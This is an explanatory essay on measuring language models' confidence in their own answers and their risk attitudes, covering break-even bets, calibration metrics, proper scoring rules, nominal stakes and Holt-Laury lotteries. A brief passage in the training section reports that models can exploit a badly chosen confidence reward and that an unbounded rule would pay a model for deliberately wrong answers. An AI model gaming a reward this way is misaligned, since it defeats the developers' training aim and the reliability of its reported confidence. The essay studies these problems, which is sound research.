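# Measuring language models' risk attitudes and their confidence in their own answers through incentivised choices

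## What a bet on one's own answer reveals

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to continue text from very large amounts of it, and can therefore answer questions in ordinary language. Its wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones. Researchers would like to know what probability a model assigns to its own answer being right, and whether that probability affects what it does. They can ask it for a percentage. They can also offer it a bet, which it is free to decline, where it gains something if the answer is right and loses something if the answer is wrong. The possible gain and loss serve as the incentive, and researchers record whether the model accepts.

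Suppose a model passes on the simplest bet on its own answer, in which a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer scores −1, and passing scores 0.

The model may have passed because it doubted its answer or because it disliked the gamble, and the pass alone doesn't show which. If it put its chance of being right at 40%, answering was worth 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2 points on average, so passing was the better choice. If it put the chance at 70% but weighed a lost point three times as heavily as a won one, answering was worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so passing was again the better choice.

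In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) put models in nearly this position. They offered each model nine contracts in sequence, each for a programming task that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that a model had an even chance of being able to do each one. Accepting or declining every contract therefore gave an expected profit of zero. To do better, a model had to distinguish the tasks it could do from those it couldn't. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that ordinary benchmarks don't separate how a model perceives a risk from how it acts on it, so a model that misjudges a risk looks the same as one that is risk-seeking.

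### Expected utility and risk attitude

The usual way to keep the two explanations apart on paper is expected utility. List the possible outcomes of a choice, write down how much the agent values each one (its utility, u), multiply each value by the probability of that outcome, and add up. For a bet on an answer that has probability p of being right, this gives

expected utility of answering = p × u(gain) + (1 − p) × u(loss),

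and the agent answers if the total exceeds the utility of passing. Belief sits in p. Taste sits in u. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls this the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, though it lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that the theory covers all rational preferences. For measurement the theory has a humbler job. It is bookkeeping, a way to say which part of a choice came from p and which from u, and nobody has to suppose that a model carries out the sum.

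Risk attitude is how an agent chooses between a sure outcome and a gamble with fixed probabilities. For example, an agent might be offered either 10 points for certain or a coin toss for 20 points or nothing. Both options average 10 points. A risk-neutral agent, whose utility rises in proportion to points, is indifferent between them, while a risk-averse agent takes the sure 10 and a risk-seeking agent tosses the coin. A risk-averse agent's utility flattens out as points accumulate. If utility is the square root of points, the sure 10 has a utility of 3.16, while the toss has an expected utility of only 0.5 × 4.47 = 2.24. Everyone knows the coin's odds, so there can be no disagreement about the probability, but a bet on the model's own answer comes with no stated odds.

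A model's stated confidence therefore needs to be distinguished from its operative belief. Stated confidence is the probability of being right that the model reports in words or numbers. Operative belief is the probability that would explain its choices, given its risk attitude. Experiments have to test whether the two agree, and a researcher who puts stated confidence into the formula assumes that they do.

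### The break-even threshold

Let a right answer gain g points, a wrong one lose l points, and a pass score nothing. A risk-neutral agent should answer when

p × g − (1 − p) × l > 0, which rearranges to p > l / (g + l).

The break-even threshold, l / (g + l), is the probability of success at which the bet is worth the same as passing. With a gain g of 1 and a loss l of 3, it is 3/4. An agent that puts its chance of being right at 80% expects 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2 points and should answer; at 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and should pass. If a right answer instead gains 3 and a wrong one loses 1, the threshold drops to 1/4, so the agent should answer even at 30%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, which is why tests that only count right answers reward guessing.

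Experimenters write the same bet in several ways. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fix the gain at 1 and vary the penalty λ. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) choose a gain and a loss that add up to 1, which sets the threshold τ directly and makes the expected score for answering p − τ. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tests a rule from Kalai and colleagues under which errors lose no points and abstaining, or declining to answer, earns t points.

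| Design | Right | Wrong | Pass | Break-even threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | +1 | −λ | 0 | λ / (1 + λ) |
| Terven and colleagues | 1 − τ | −τ | 0 | τ |
| Moon, after Kalai and colleagues | 1 | 0 | t | t |

Subtracting t from every payoff in the last row gives the row above it, so the two are the same bet to a risk-neutral agent. They may differ for an agent that minds losing a point more than missing one, because nobody loses points under the rule of Kalai and colleagues. The choice of wording is therefore harmless only if the agent is already known to be risk-neutral, and risk attitude is one of the things being measured.

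Risk aversion raises the threshold. If a loss weighs k times as much as an equal gain, the agent answers only when its belief that it is right exceeds kl / (g + kl). With k = 3, the plain +1/−1 bet has a personal threshold of 0.75 instead of 0.5. A pass shows that the operative belief was below the agent's personal threshold, but we can't tell either value from it, and a later section proves that no single choice can reveal them. Real choices are also noisy. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, describe abstention as two stages, a confidence signal and then a comparison of that signal with a threshold, which may be noisy. They fit a curve to many decisions and define the threshold as the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer and to abstain.

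### Ten answers, two ways to be wrong

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, distinguish two ways a belief about one's own answers can be accurate. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the hit rate, the share of answers that are correct. With good calibration, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Discrimination, which they call sensitivity, is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Overconfidence is a calibration error, the amount by which mean confidence exceeds the hit rate.

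In an invented example, two models, A and B, give the same ten answers, six right and four wrong, but with different levels of confidence.

| Answers | Outcome | Confidence of A | Confidence of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 6 | right | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 8 to 10 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Model A reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. Model B is also right 60% of the time but reports 91% confidence on average, so its overconfidence is 0.31. Even so, the answers it gives higher confidence to are mostly right.

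The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. For A, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 12/24 = 0.5, the value expected by chance. For B, 15 pairs are in the correct order, 8 are ties and 1 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79.

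Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only how far confidence levels are from hit rates. Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and hit rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. A has one bin and no gap, so its ECE is 0. B has six answers at 0.95, of which five are right (a gap of 0.12), and four at 0.85, of which one is right (a gap of 0.60), so its ECE is 0.31. The researcher chooses the bin width, which can affect the result because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel when they fall in the same bin.

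The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. A scores (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24. B scores 0.31, which is worse, even though A cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones at all. Terven and colleagues warn that the Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to separate outcomes. In B's score, 0.15 comes from stated confidence that doesn't match how often B is right, and the other 0.16 comes from uncertainty that remains after B sorts its answers into two groups.

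That split matters because the 0.15 is easy to remove. Replacing B's 0.95 and 0.85 with the hit rates of those two groups, 0.83 and 0.25, lowers the Brier score to 0.16. AUROC stays the same because the order of the answers does. Kumaran and colleagues apply a correction of this kind, called temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits (the raw scores from which its probabilities are computed) by one constant. It improves calibration without changing AUROC. They fit the constant on a separate set of 1,000 questions, whereas the example here uses the same ten answers for fitting and testing, which would be invalid in a real evaluation and is done only to show the arithmetic. Relabelling cannot separate A's right answers from its wrong ones, because A gives them all the same number.

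Suppose each model scores +1 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, and answers whenever its confidence exceeds the threshold of 0.75.

| | A | B | B, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Points from ten bets at +1/−3 | 0 | −6 | +2 |

A passes ten times, while B accepts ten times and loses heavily. Only the relabelled B, which has both properties, makes a profit. It answers six questions, gets five right and passes on the rest.

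### Paying for an honest number

A researcher who wants a probability instead of a yes or no has to design the payment so that an honest report is worthwhile. A scoring rule assigns a score to each pair of report and outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call such a rule proper if the forecaster maximises her expected score by reporting the distribution she believes in, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts how the idea matured in the 1970s among people who assessed forecasts, in meteorology and other fields.

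The squared error behind the Brier score is strictly proper. Let q be the agent's belief that its answer is right and r the number it reports. Its expected penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²
= (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The agent cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when r = q. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, gives the same short proof. With a belief of 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.25 for an exaggerated 0.9. The distance between report and outcome must be squared, because with the plain distance as the penalty, the honest 0.7 would have an expected penalty of 0.42 and a report of 1.0 only 0.30, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

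This rule is closely related to the bets above. If we offer the agent the bet of Terven and colleagues at every threshold from 0 to 1 at once, and treat its report r as accepting every bet with a threshold below r, the accepted bets together pay r − r²/2 if the answer is right and −r²/2 if it is wrong. This is the squared-error rule again, up to scale and a term that depends only on whether the answer was right. Moon cites the general result that proper scoring rules are mixtures of such threshold scores. A stated probability under a proper rule is therefore in effect a set of decisions to answer or pass, made at different thresholds.

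It also shares their weakness, which is that the proof assumes risk neutrality. An agent that believes 0.7 and reports 0.7 faces a penalty of 0.09 if its answer is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. If it reports 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 either way. A risk-averse agent may well shade its report towards 0.5, accepting a slightly worse average for a narrower spread. The researcher would then mistake caution about the payment for doubt about the answer.

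### Different faults, different repairs

Model B accepted every bet at +1/−3 and finished on −6. It may be acting on the confidence levels it states, 0.95 and 0.85, and correctly accepting because both exceed the break-even probability of 0.75. Or it may be acting on the accurate probabilities, 0.83 and 0.25, rather than the ones it states, and like gambling enough to take a bet it expects to lose three times out of four. The score is −6 either way. Moon makes the same point about real models, that a negative total alone can't distinguish not knowing from deciding badly.

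If the estimates are at fault, B needs better estimates. Making it more cautious instead would help only under payoffs like these. An instruction to answer only above 90% would bring its score to +2 here, but with +5 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, it would make B skip the four doubtful questions, which would then be worth answering. If the fault is an appetite for risk, B's estimates are already good and it needs a different decision rule. That rule could come from training or from a program outside the model that compares the confidence with the threshold and makes the choice.

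Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, call the two processes monitoring and control, as psychologists do. Experiments so far have found problems with both. Barkan and colleagues conclude that their models chose sensibly given confidence estimates that were too high, which points to a problem with monitoring. Wang and colleagues found models that kept answering as the penalty rose, which points to a problem with control. Imposing the break-even rule from outside raised the score of every model they tested on HLE, a very hard set of questions. At high penalties, however, every model still scored below zero, the score it would have earned by passing on every question. The rule relied only on the models' stated confidence, which had an expected calibration error of 0.47 to 0.85.

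## Choosing the stakes: what can count as an incentive for a model

The bets described so far pay in points or dollars that the model never receives. Experimental economists would not accept this with human subjects. When they ask people to solve problems or state probabilities, they usually pay real money according to the result, so that a careless or false answer costs the participant money. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) describes similar reasoning behind "real-effort tasks", such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table. Economists like these tasks because doing them well takes time and attention, unlike ticking a box on a questionnaire.

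A model doesn't keep what it wins, so researchers use substitutes for real rewards. The simplest is points. A researcher writes the possible gain and loss into the prompt, changes the numbers, and records whether the model's choices change with them. This can show that choices respond to payoffs, but not that the model wants points or would choose the same way if something real depended on the result.

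A fictional currency gives the model a balance that carries over from one bet to the next. Researchers can then see how much the model stakes and whether it bets more cautiously after a loss. But the balance also limits how much the model can stake, so the size of a bet depends partly on the results of earlier ones.

Hypothetical money has a different drawback. Models learn from text in which people often discuss dollars, so a model's choice about $1,000 may reproduce what people write about $1,000. That choice is useful for predicting how the model would handle a budget, but it is weaker evidence of a risk attitude that would also appear if the stakes were points.

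Points, fictional currency and hypothetical money are all nominal stakes, which exist only in the prompt. Reward during training, by contrast, changes the model, even if nobody tells the model about the reward. A program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

### Tips, threats and good causes

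In economics experiments, payment makes participants try harder and attaches consequences to their choices. Most experiments that promise tips to models have tested only whether the models try harder.

Belotti and colleagues gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight real-effort tasks, with 20 attempts at each. They promised a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer in one version of the prompt and said there was no payment in another. The models got 68.6% right with the bonus and 68.1% without it. When the researchers also told the models they were human participants, the models got 68.6% right with or without the bonus. The estimated effects are all smaller than their standard errors, so there is no clear evidence that the bonus changed accuracy. Some of the reported p-values exceed 1, which is impossible, but this conclusion doesn't depend on them.

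Belotti and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a model always exerts maximum effort, because each query triggers a fixed computation. Their data don't establish this. Four of the eight tasks already had hit rates of 90% or more, and a limit of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) per response, including reasoning, left little room for extra work.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that models did better work when urged to, but not when the work could bring about an outcome they preferred. Seven models first chose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and the researchers fitted a utility ranking to each model's choices. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fit. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, whose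 sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. A panel of other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was attached to which. It preferred the entry written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a prompt that mentioned no outcome. When the researchers instead urged the models to do well, the panel preferred the result 76.8% of the time.

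Even if a utility function fitted to a model's choices predicts further choices very well, the outcomes the function ranks highest may be useless as incentives for effort.

Promises seem to affect which task a model picks. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, by placing a short statement before a task. One statement promised $1,000 for success, and others threatened punishment or called the task pointless. When the models could choose between two tasks, they picked a task more often if it came with the money or the threat. Money and threats had mixed effects on the quality of the work, but calling the task pointless reliably lowered it. A bet on an answer only requires the stakes to affect the model's choice. But these results don't show that models can weigh a gain against a loss and a probability,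 which is much harder than picking the task with $1,000 attached.

### Telling the model its goal

A model that reads about points has to work out what they are for. It is tempting to tell it, but the added sentence can decide the result. Consider this prompt:

> Answer the question below or reply PASS. You start with 4 points. A right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and a pass leaves your points unchanged.

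Its twin is identical except for one more sentence:

> Answer the question below or reply PASS. You start with 4 points. A right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and a pass leaves your points unchanged. Your goal is to maximise your expected score.

The second prompt tells the model to be risk-neutral. Two other endings would give it different instructions.

| Sentence added | Threshold it sets | What the choices reflect |
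|---|---|---|
| None | None | Operative belief and the model's own risk attitude |
| "Your goal is to maximise your expected score." | 0.75 | Operative belief, compliance and arithmetic |
| "Your utility is the logarithm of your points." | 0.86 | Operative belief, compliance and harder arithmetic |
| "Pass if you are unsure." | Unstated | Operative belief and the model's reading of "unsure" |

The 0.86 threshold comes from comparing expected utilities. A right answer leaves the model with 5 points, a wrong one with 1, and a pass with 4. Since the logarithm of 1 is zero, answering is better when p × ln 5 > ln 4, or p > 0.86. A model that is 80% sure and follows instructions will therefore answer when told to maximise its expected score and pass when told that its utility is logarithmic. This switch from risk-neutral to risk-averse behaviour reflects only the change in the prompt.

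The instruction "Pass if you are unsure" encourages caution but doesn't specify how much. Suppose a right answer gains 3 points and a wrong one loses 1, so that answering breaks even at 25% confidence. A model that is 60% sure might still follow the instruction and pass. That would look like extreme risk aversion, but the model may have treated the instruction as more important than the points.

Telling the model what goal to pursue is reasonable if the researcher only wants to learn its operative belief, because this removes one unknown. The researcher must check that the model follows the instruction, for example by offering the same +1/−3 bet on a random draw with a stated 80% chance of winning. A model told to maximise its expected score should accept. If it declines, its refusals to bet on its own answers can't be attributed to doubt. A researcher who wants to measure risk attitude has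 to leave out the goal, and should try several neutral wordings in case one phrase is responsible for the result. The wording of Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment needs the same scrutiny.

### Todasco's betting pilot

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), a preregistered pilot, changed the goal along with the stakes. It studied models' confidence in other models' answers, which may differ from confidence in their own. Six models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions with checkable answers. Three others (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) then predicted whether each of the six had answered each question correctly. They saw the question and a short description of the answering model, but not its name or answer. The questions came in four rounds of 25, and after each round the predictors learned which answers had been right.

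In the control condition, the predictors only made predictions. In the betting condition, they started with 1,000,000 "LLMCoin" and staked between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction, winning the stake if the prediction was right and losing it if it was wrong. The total staked in a round could not exceed the current balance. Each predictor went through each condition three times, which gave 5,400 predictions per condition.

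Accuracy was 79.1% in the control condition and 81.5% with betting, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.089). Between the first and last rounds, accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points with betting and 2.9 points without it (p = 0.011), but part of that gap arose because the betting runs started 4.1 points lower. Todasco's main finding was that larger bets were right more often.

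| Stake (LLMCoin) | Predictions | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 and above | 170 | 98.8% |

The pilot can't show that the coins caused the difference in accuracy. Todasco introduced the control predictor as "a careful forecaster" and the betting predictor as "an expert gambler and forecaster" who hoped to earn a lot of LLMCoin. The goal also changed from making correct predictions to maximising the balance, as did the output format. Zhou and Ackerman found that calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" was enough to raise their judges' ratings of its writing, so the change of persona alone could have affected accuracy.

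The link between stake and accuracy may also have arisen because predictors had more coins to bet in later rounds, when accuracy was higher. The starting balance of 1,000,000 coins allowed an average stake of at most 6,667 in the first round, while the average balance of 4.3 million before the last round allowed about 28,700. Accuracy rose from 75.3% to 87.2% over the same period. Large bets would therefore have tended to fall in the more accurate rounds even if a predictor staked the same amount on every prediction within a round. Comparing large and small bets within each round would remove this problem.

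Much of the task was working out which models were good. Four of the six answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, and the other two answered 22% and 38% correctly. A predictor who always expected the four strong models to succeed and the two weak ones to fail would have been right 86% of the time, more often than the average predictor in either condition. A large stake may therefore reflect knowledge of a model's general ability and little knowledge about the particular question.

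Risk attitude also affects the stakes. "Maximise your balance" doesn't specify how much risk to take, because the final balance is uncertain. In the last round, a predictor that cared only about the average outcome would put 100,000 coins on each of its surest predictions until its coins ran out. The nine betting runs had about 38 million coins between them at the start of that round, enough for some 380 such bets, but they placed only 170 bets of 40,000 or more in the whole experiment. Perhaps many predictions looked equally sure, or perhaps the models were cautious. In one run, Qwen staked a single coin on every prediction in the first round and raised its bets only after seeing some results. It is hard to believe it was equally unsure of all 150. The stakes in this pilot help identify which predictions are likelier to be right, but nobody can convert them into probabilities without knowing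 the predictor's attitude to risk.

### The Credence Calibration Game

If a model states a probability and is scored on it, researchers don't have to interpret the size of a bet. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Credence Calibration Game, which Andrew Critch published in 2015, for language models. A model answers 50 four-option multiple-choice questions, states its confidence in each answer, and receives points under a logarithmic scoring rule, which is strictly proper, like the squared-error rule. At 90% confidence it gains 55 points if it is right and loses 87 if it is wrong. At 99% it gains only 60 points if it is right but loses 187 if it is wrong.

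After the game, the researchers placed a record of all 50 rounds in front of new questions from other tests. They tried the record alone, an instruction to reason step by step alone, and both together. These are averages over four models and three tests:

| Condition | Hit rate | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Game record | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
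| Step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

Reasoning accounted for most of the reduction in calibration error, partly because it made more answers correct, which reduces overconfidence even if the stated confidence stays the same. The game reduced the calibration error by a further 0.036 but slightly worsened discrimination.

Another comparison by Fang and colleagues suggests that the points themselves mattered little. On two of the models and two of the tests, they replaced the logarithmic rule with a linear one, which adds c − 0.25 for a right answer at confidence c and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one. They describe this rule as strictly proper too, but it rewards exaggeration, as does a penalty on the plain distance between confidence and outcome. A model that pursued points should have become more overconfident under the linear rule,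 but calibration error differed by only 0.011 on average between the two rules.

More likely, the models used the information in the record. It listed the correct answers, the running hit rate and the mean confidence, with the label "overconfident" or "underconfident" where appropriate. A model can lower its stated confidence after reading "overconfident" whether or not its score acts as an incentive.

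### Reward in training

In training, the score does have an effect. Developers commonly train models to reason by reinforcement learning: the model attempts a question, a program checks the answer, and the reward is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Like a test that only counts right answers, this reward encourages guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence q as well, and subtract the Brier penalty from the reward:

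reward = a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence earns −0.01.

It may seem that a model could do well under this rule by giving answers it knows to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. A little algebra shows why it doesn't pay. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

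p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

Whichever answer the model gives, its best report is q = p, which earns an expected reward of p². This reward grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported honestly, earns 0.25 on average.

Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scoring rules work the same way if they are bounded and suitably weighted. The logarithmic rule is unbounded. If it replaced the Brier term, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would still earn 0. The rule would still reward a model for reporting its confidence honestly, but on hard questions the model would earn more by answering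 wrongly on purpose than by trying to be right.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. With the ordinary reward, its accuracy was 63.0% and its expected calibration error was 0.37. With the Brier term, its accuracy was 62.1% and the error was 0.03. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model had also learned to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Relabelling its confidence could not have achieved this. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error averaged 0.21, which is still large but much lower than the 0.46 after ordinary training and the 0.40 before any training.

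They also tested whether a prompt could replace the Brier term in training. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis.

Two papers from 2026 examine where such training goes wrong. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows on practical datasets that models can exploit the confidence part of a badly chosen reward, and characterises the rewards that resist this. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the training procedure learns only from confidence levels that the model produces. The procedure samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above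 the group's average, so if every response claims 95% confidence, there is no 60% response to reinforce. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

Training maximises average reward, so it also comes close to satisfying the assumption of risk neutrality behind proper scoring rules. But a training reward can't serve as the incentive in a study of an existing model, because it takes effect by changing the model. Damani and colleagues also reward only the model's stated confidence and never let it choose between answering and passing, so their training doesn't ensure that the model will use its improved confidence when it faces that choice.

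### When nominal stakes are enough

The best argument for nominal stakes is that models in use face no other kind. A company can write in a prompt that the penalty for a wrong answer is three times the reward for a right one, but it can't make the model bear that penalty. Researchers can test whether the model's choices respond to that sentence by changing only the numbers. A failure to respond matters in practice, whatever the cause. The models tested by Wang and colleagues kept answering as the penalty rose, which would cause the same losses whether they misunderstood the penalty or gave it no weight.

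The argument against treating points as an incentive is that a false report has no real consequence for the model. The proof that a proper scoring rule favours honesty assumes an agent that prefers a higher score. A model that reports 95% confidence in every answer loses points, but the loss does not change the model. Even a sensible response to payoffs could come from patterns in the training text, since people who write about heavy penalties also tend to write about caution.

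That objection is much more damaging to stated probabilities than to choices. If a model passes more often when the penalty rises, the researcher has observed the behaviour of interest and doesn't need a theory of what the model wants. But describing a scoring rule in the prompt doesn't make a stated 80% more trustworthy. Fang and colleagues' models reported confidence of nearly the same quality under a rule that rewards exaggeration, so researchers have to check such numbers against how often the answers are correct.

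## Measuring risk attitude with lotteries whose odds are stated

A model's bet on its own answer depends on two unknowns, its confidence in the answer and its attitude to risk. A lottery with stated odds leaves only the risk attitude unknown, because the prompt supplies the probability. It makes sense to start with lotteries and turn to bets on answers once it is clear how the model handles known odds.

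A lottery test measures risk attitude only if the model reads the odds correctly. A model that confuses a 10% chance of losing with a 10% chance of winning will appear to have a strange attitude to risk. A good test therefore includes some choices that anyone who understood the odds would get right.

### The Holt and Laury price list

Many tests of models' risk attitudes borrow from one designed for people. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave 212 people at three universities a list of ten choices between two lotteries. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. In each choice, both options have the same chance of paying their higher amount, and that chance rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last.

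| Row | Chance of higher payoff | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | +$1.17 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | +$0.16 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | −$0.18 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | −$0.51 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | −$0.85 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | −$1.85 |

In row 4, A is worth 0.4 × 2.00 + 0.6 × 1.60 = $1.76 on average and B is worth 0.4 × 3.85 + 0.6 × 0.10 = $1.60. From row 5 on, B is worth more on average. A risk-neutral agent therefore chooses A in the first four rows and B in the last six. A risk-averse agent keeps choosing A in later rows, accepting a lower average payoff to avoid the chance of getting only $0.10. In row 10, A pays $2.00 for certain and B pays $3.85 for certain. Choosing A there is a mistake however cautious the agent is, so the last row also tests comprehension.

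### From a switching row to a coefficient

To compare agents across different lists, economists usually convert the number of safe choices into a coefficient. The most common formula assumes constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r),

with the natural logarithm of x taking its place when r = 1. The coefficient r is zero for a risk-neutral agent, positive for a risk-averse one and negative for a risk-seeking one.

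An agent with r = 0.5 has utility proportional to the square root of the payoff. In row 6, the average square root is 0.6 × √2.00 + 0.4 × √1.60 = 1.35 for A and 0.6 × √3.85 + 0.4 × √0.10 = 1.30 for B, so the agent still prefers A. In row 7, the averages are 1.37 for A and 1.47 for B, so the agent switches to B after six safe choices.

Any r between 0.41 and 0.68 produces six safe choices. A and B have equal expected utility in row 6 when r is 0.41, and in row 7 when r is 0.68. Holt and Laury's intervals for the whole list are below, with the share of people in each.

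| Safe choices | Interval for r | Small real payoffs | 20 times larger, hypothetical | 20 times larger, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | below −0.95 | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| 2 | −0.95 to −0.49 | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | −0.49 to −0.15 | 6% | 8% | 4% |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 26% | 29% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26% | 16% | 19% |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 13% | 9% | 22% |
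| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | 3% | 3% | 11% |
| 9 to 10 | above 1.37 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

Under constant relative risk aversion, multiplying every payoff by the same number should leave the switching row unchanged, because the multiplier cancels out of the comparison. With real money, however, people made more safe choices as the payoffs grew, averaging 5.2 at the original scale, 6.0 at 20 times that scale and 7.2 at 90 times. With hypothetical money, the average stayed close to five at every scale. A coefficient therefore describes behaviour at only one size of stake. Since models play only for nominal stakes, the human results with hypothetical money are the fairer comparison.

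### Other ways to ask

Researchers can also present gambles one at a time instead of in a list. *Evaluating Risk Preferences in GPT Models* (Chen, Domingo and Hayes) used single gambles, such as a sure loss of $10 against a 10% chance of losing $100. It combined 20 sure amounts with 19 probabilities to make 380 gambles, gave both options in each the same average outcome, and put each gamble to the model 50 times. Single gambles suit models well because the answer is one letter and the researcher can ask each question in a fresh conversation, so that no answer influences the next. In a list, a model can see its earlier choices and may switch only once just to keep its answers consistent. But one gamble shows only whether the model's risk aversion is above or below a certain level.

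The certainty equivalent measures how far an agent is from risk neutrality. It is the sure amount that the agent values exactly as much as a given gamble. For a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing, a certainty equivalent below 10 indicates risk aversion and one above 10 indicates risk seeking. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) kept that gamble fixed, offered eleven sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens, 50 times each, and estimated the amount at which the model was equally likely to choose either option. The estimate for several models was 9.5, which isn't evidence of risk aversion even though it is below 10. A risk-neutral model gambles when offered 9 tokens and may choose either option when offered 10. If it always takes the 10, its estimate is 9.5, because the list has no amounts between 9 and 10.

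The spacing of the sure amounts can also bias the result. The prompt in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) spaces them logarithmically between the gamble's two outcomes. If those outcomes are $10 and $1,000, the middle of the list is $100, but a gamble with even odds averages $505. A model that simply switched halfway down the list would therefore look extremely risk-averse. The prompt also gives the model a persona whose risk preference the turning point should reflect, so it measures how well the model plays that persona.

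Asking for the certainty equivalent outright would be quicker, but a person selling a gamble has a reason to name a high price. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed a pricing mechanism in 1964 that removes this reason. The agent owns the gamble and names the lowest price at which it would sell. The researcher then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as the named price, the agent sells at the drawn price; otherwise it keeps the gamble and plays it.

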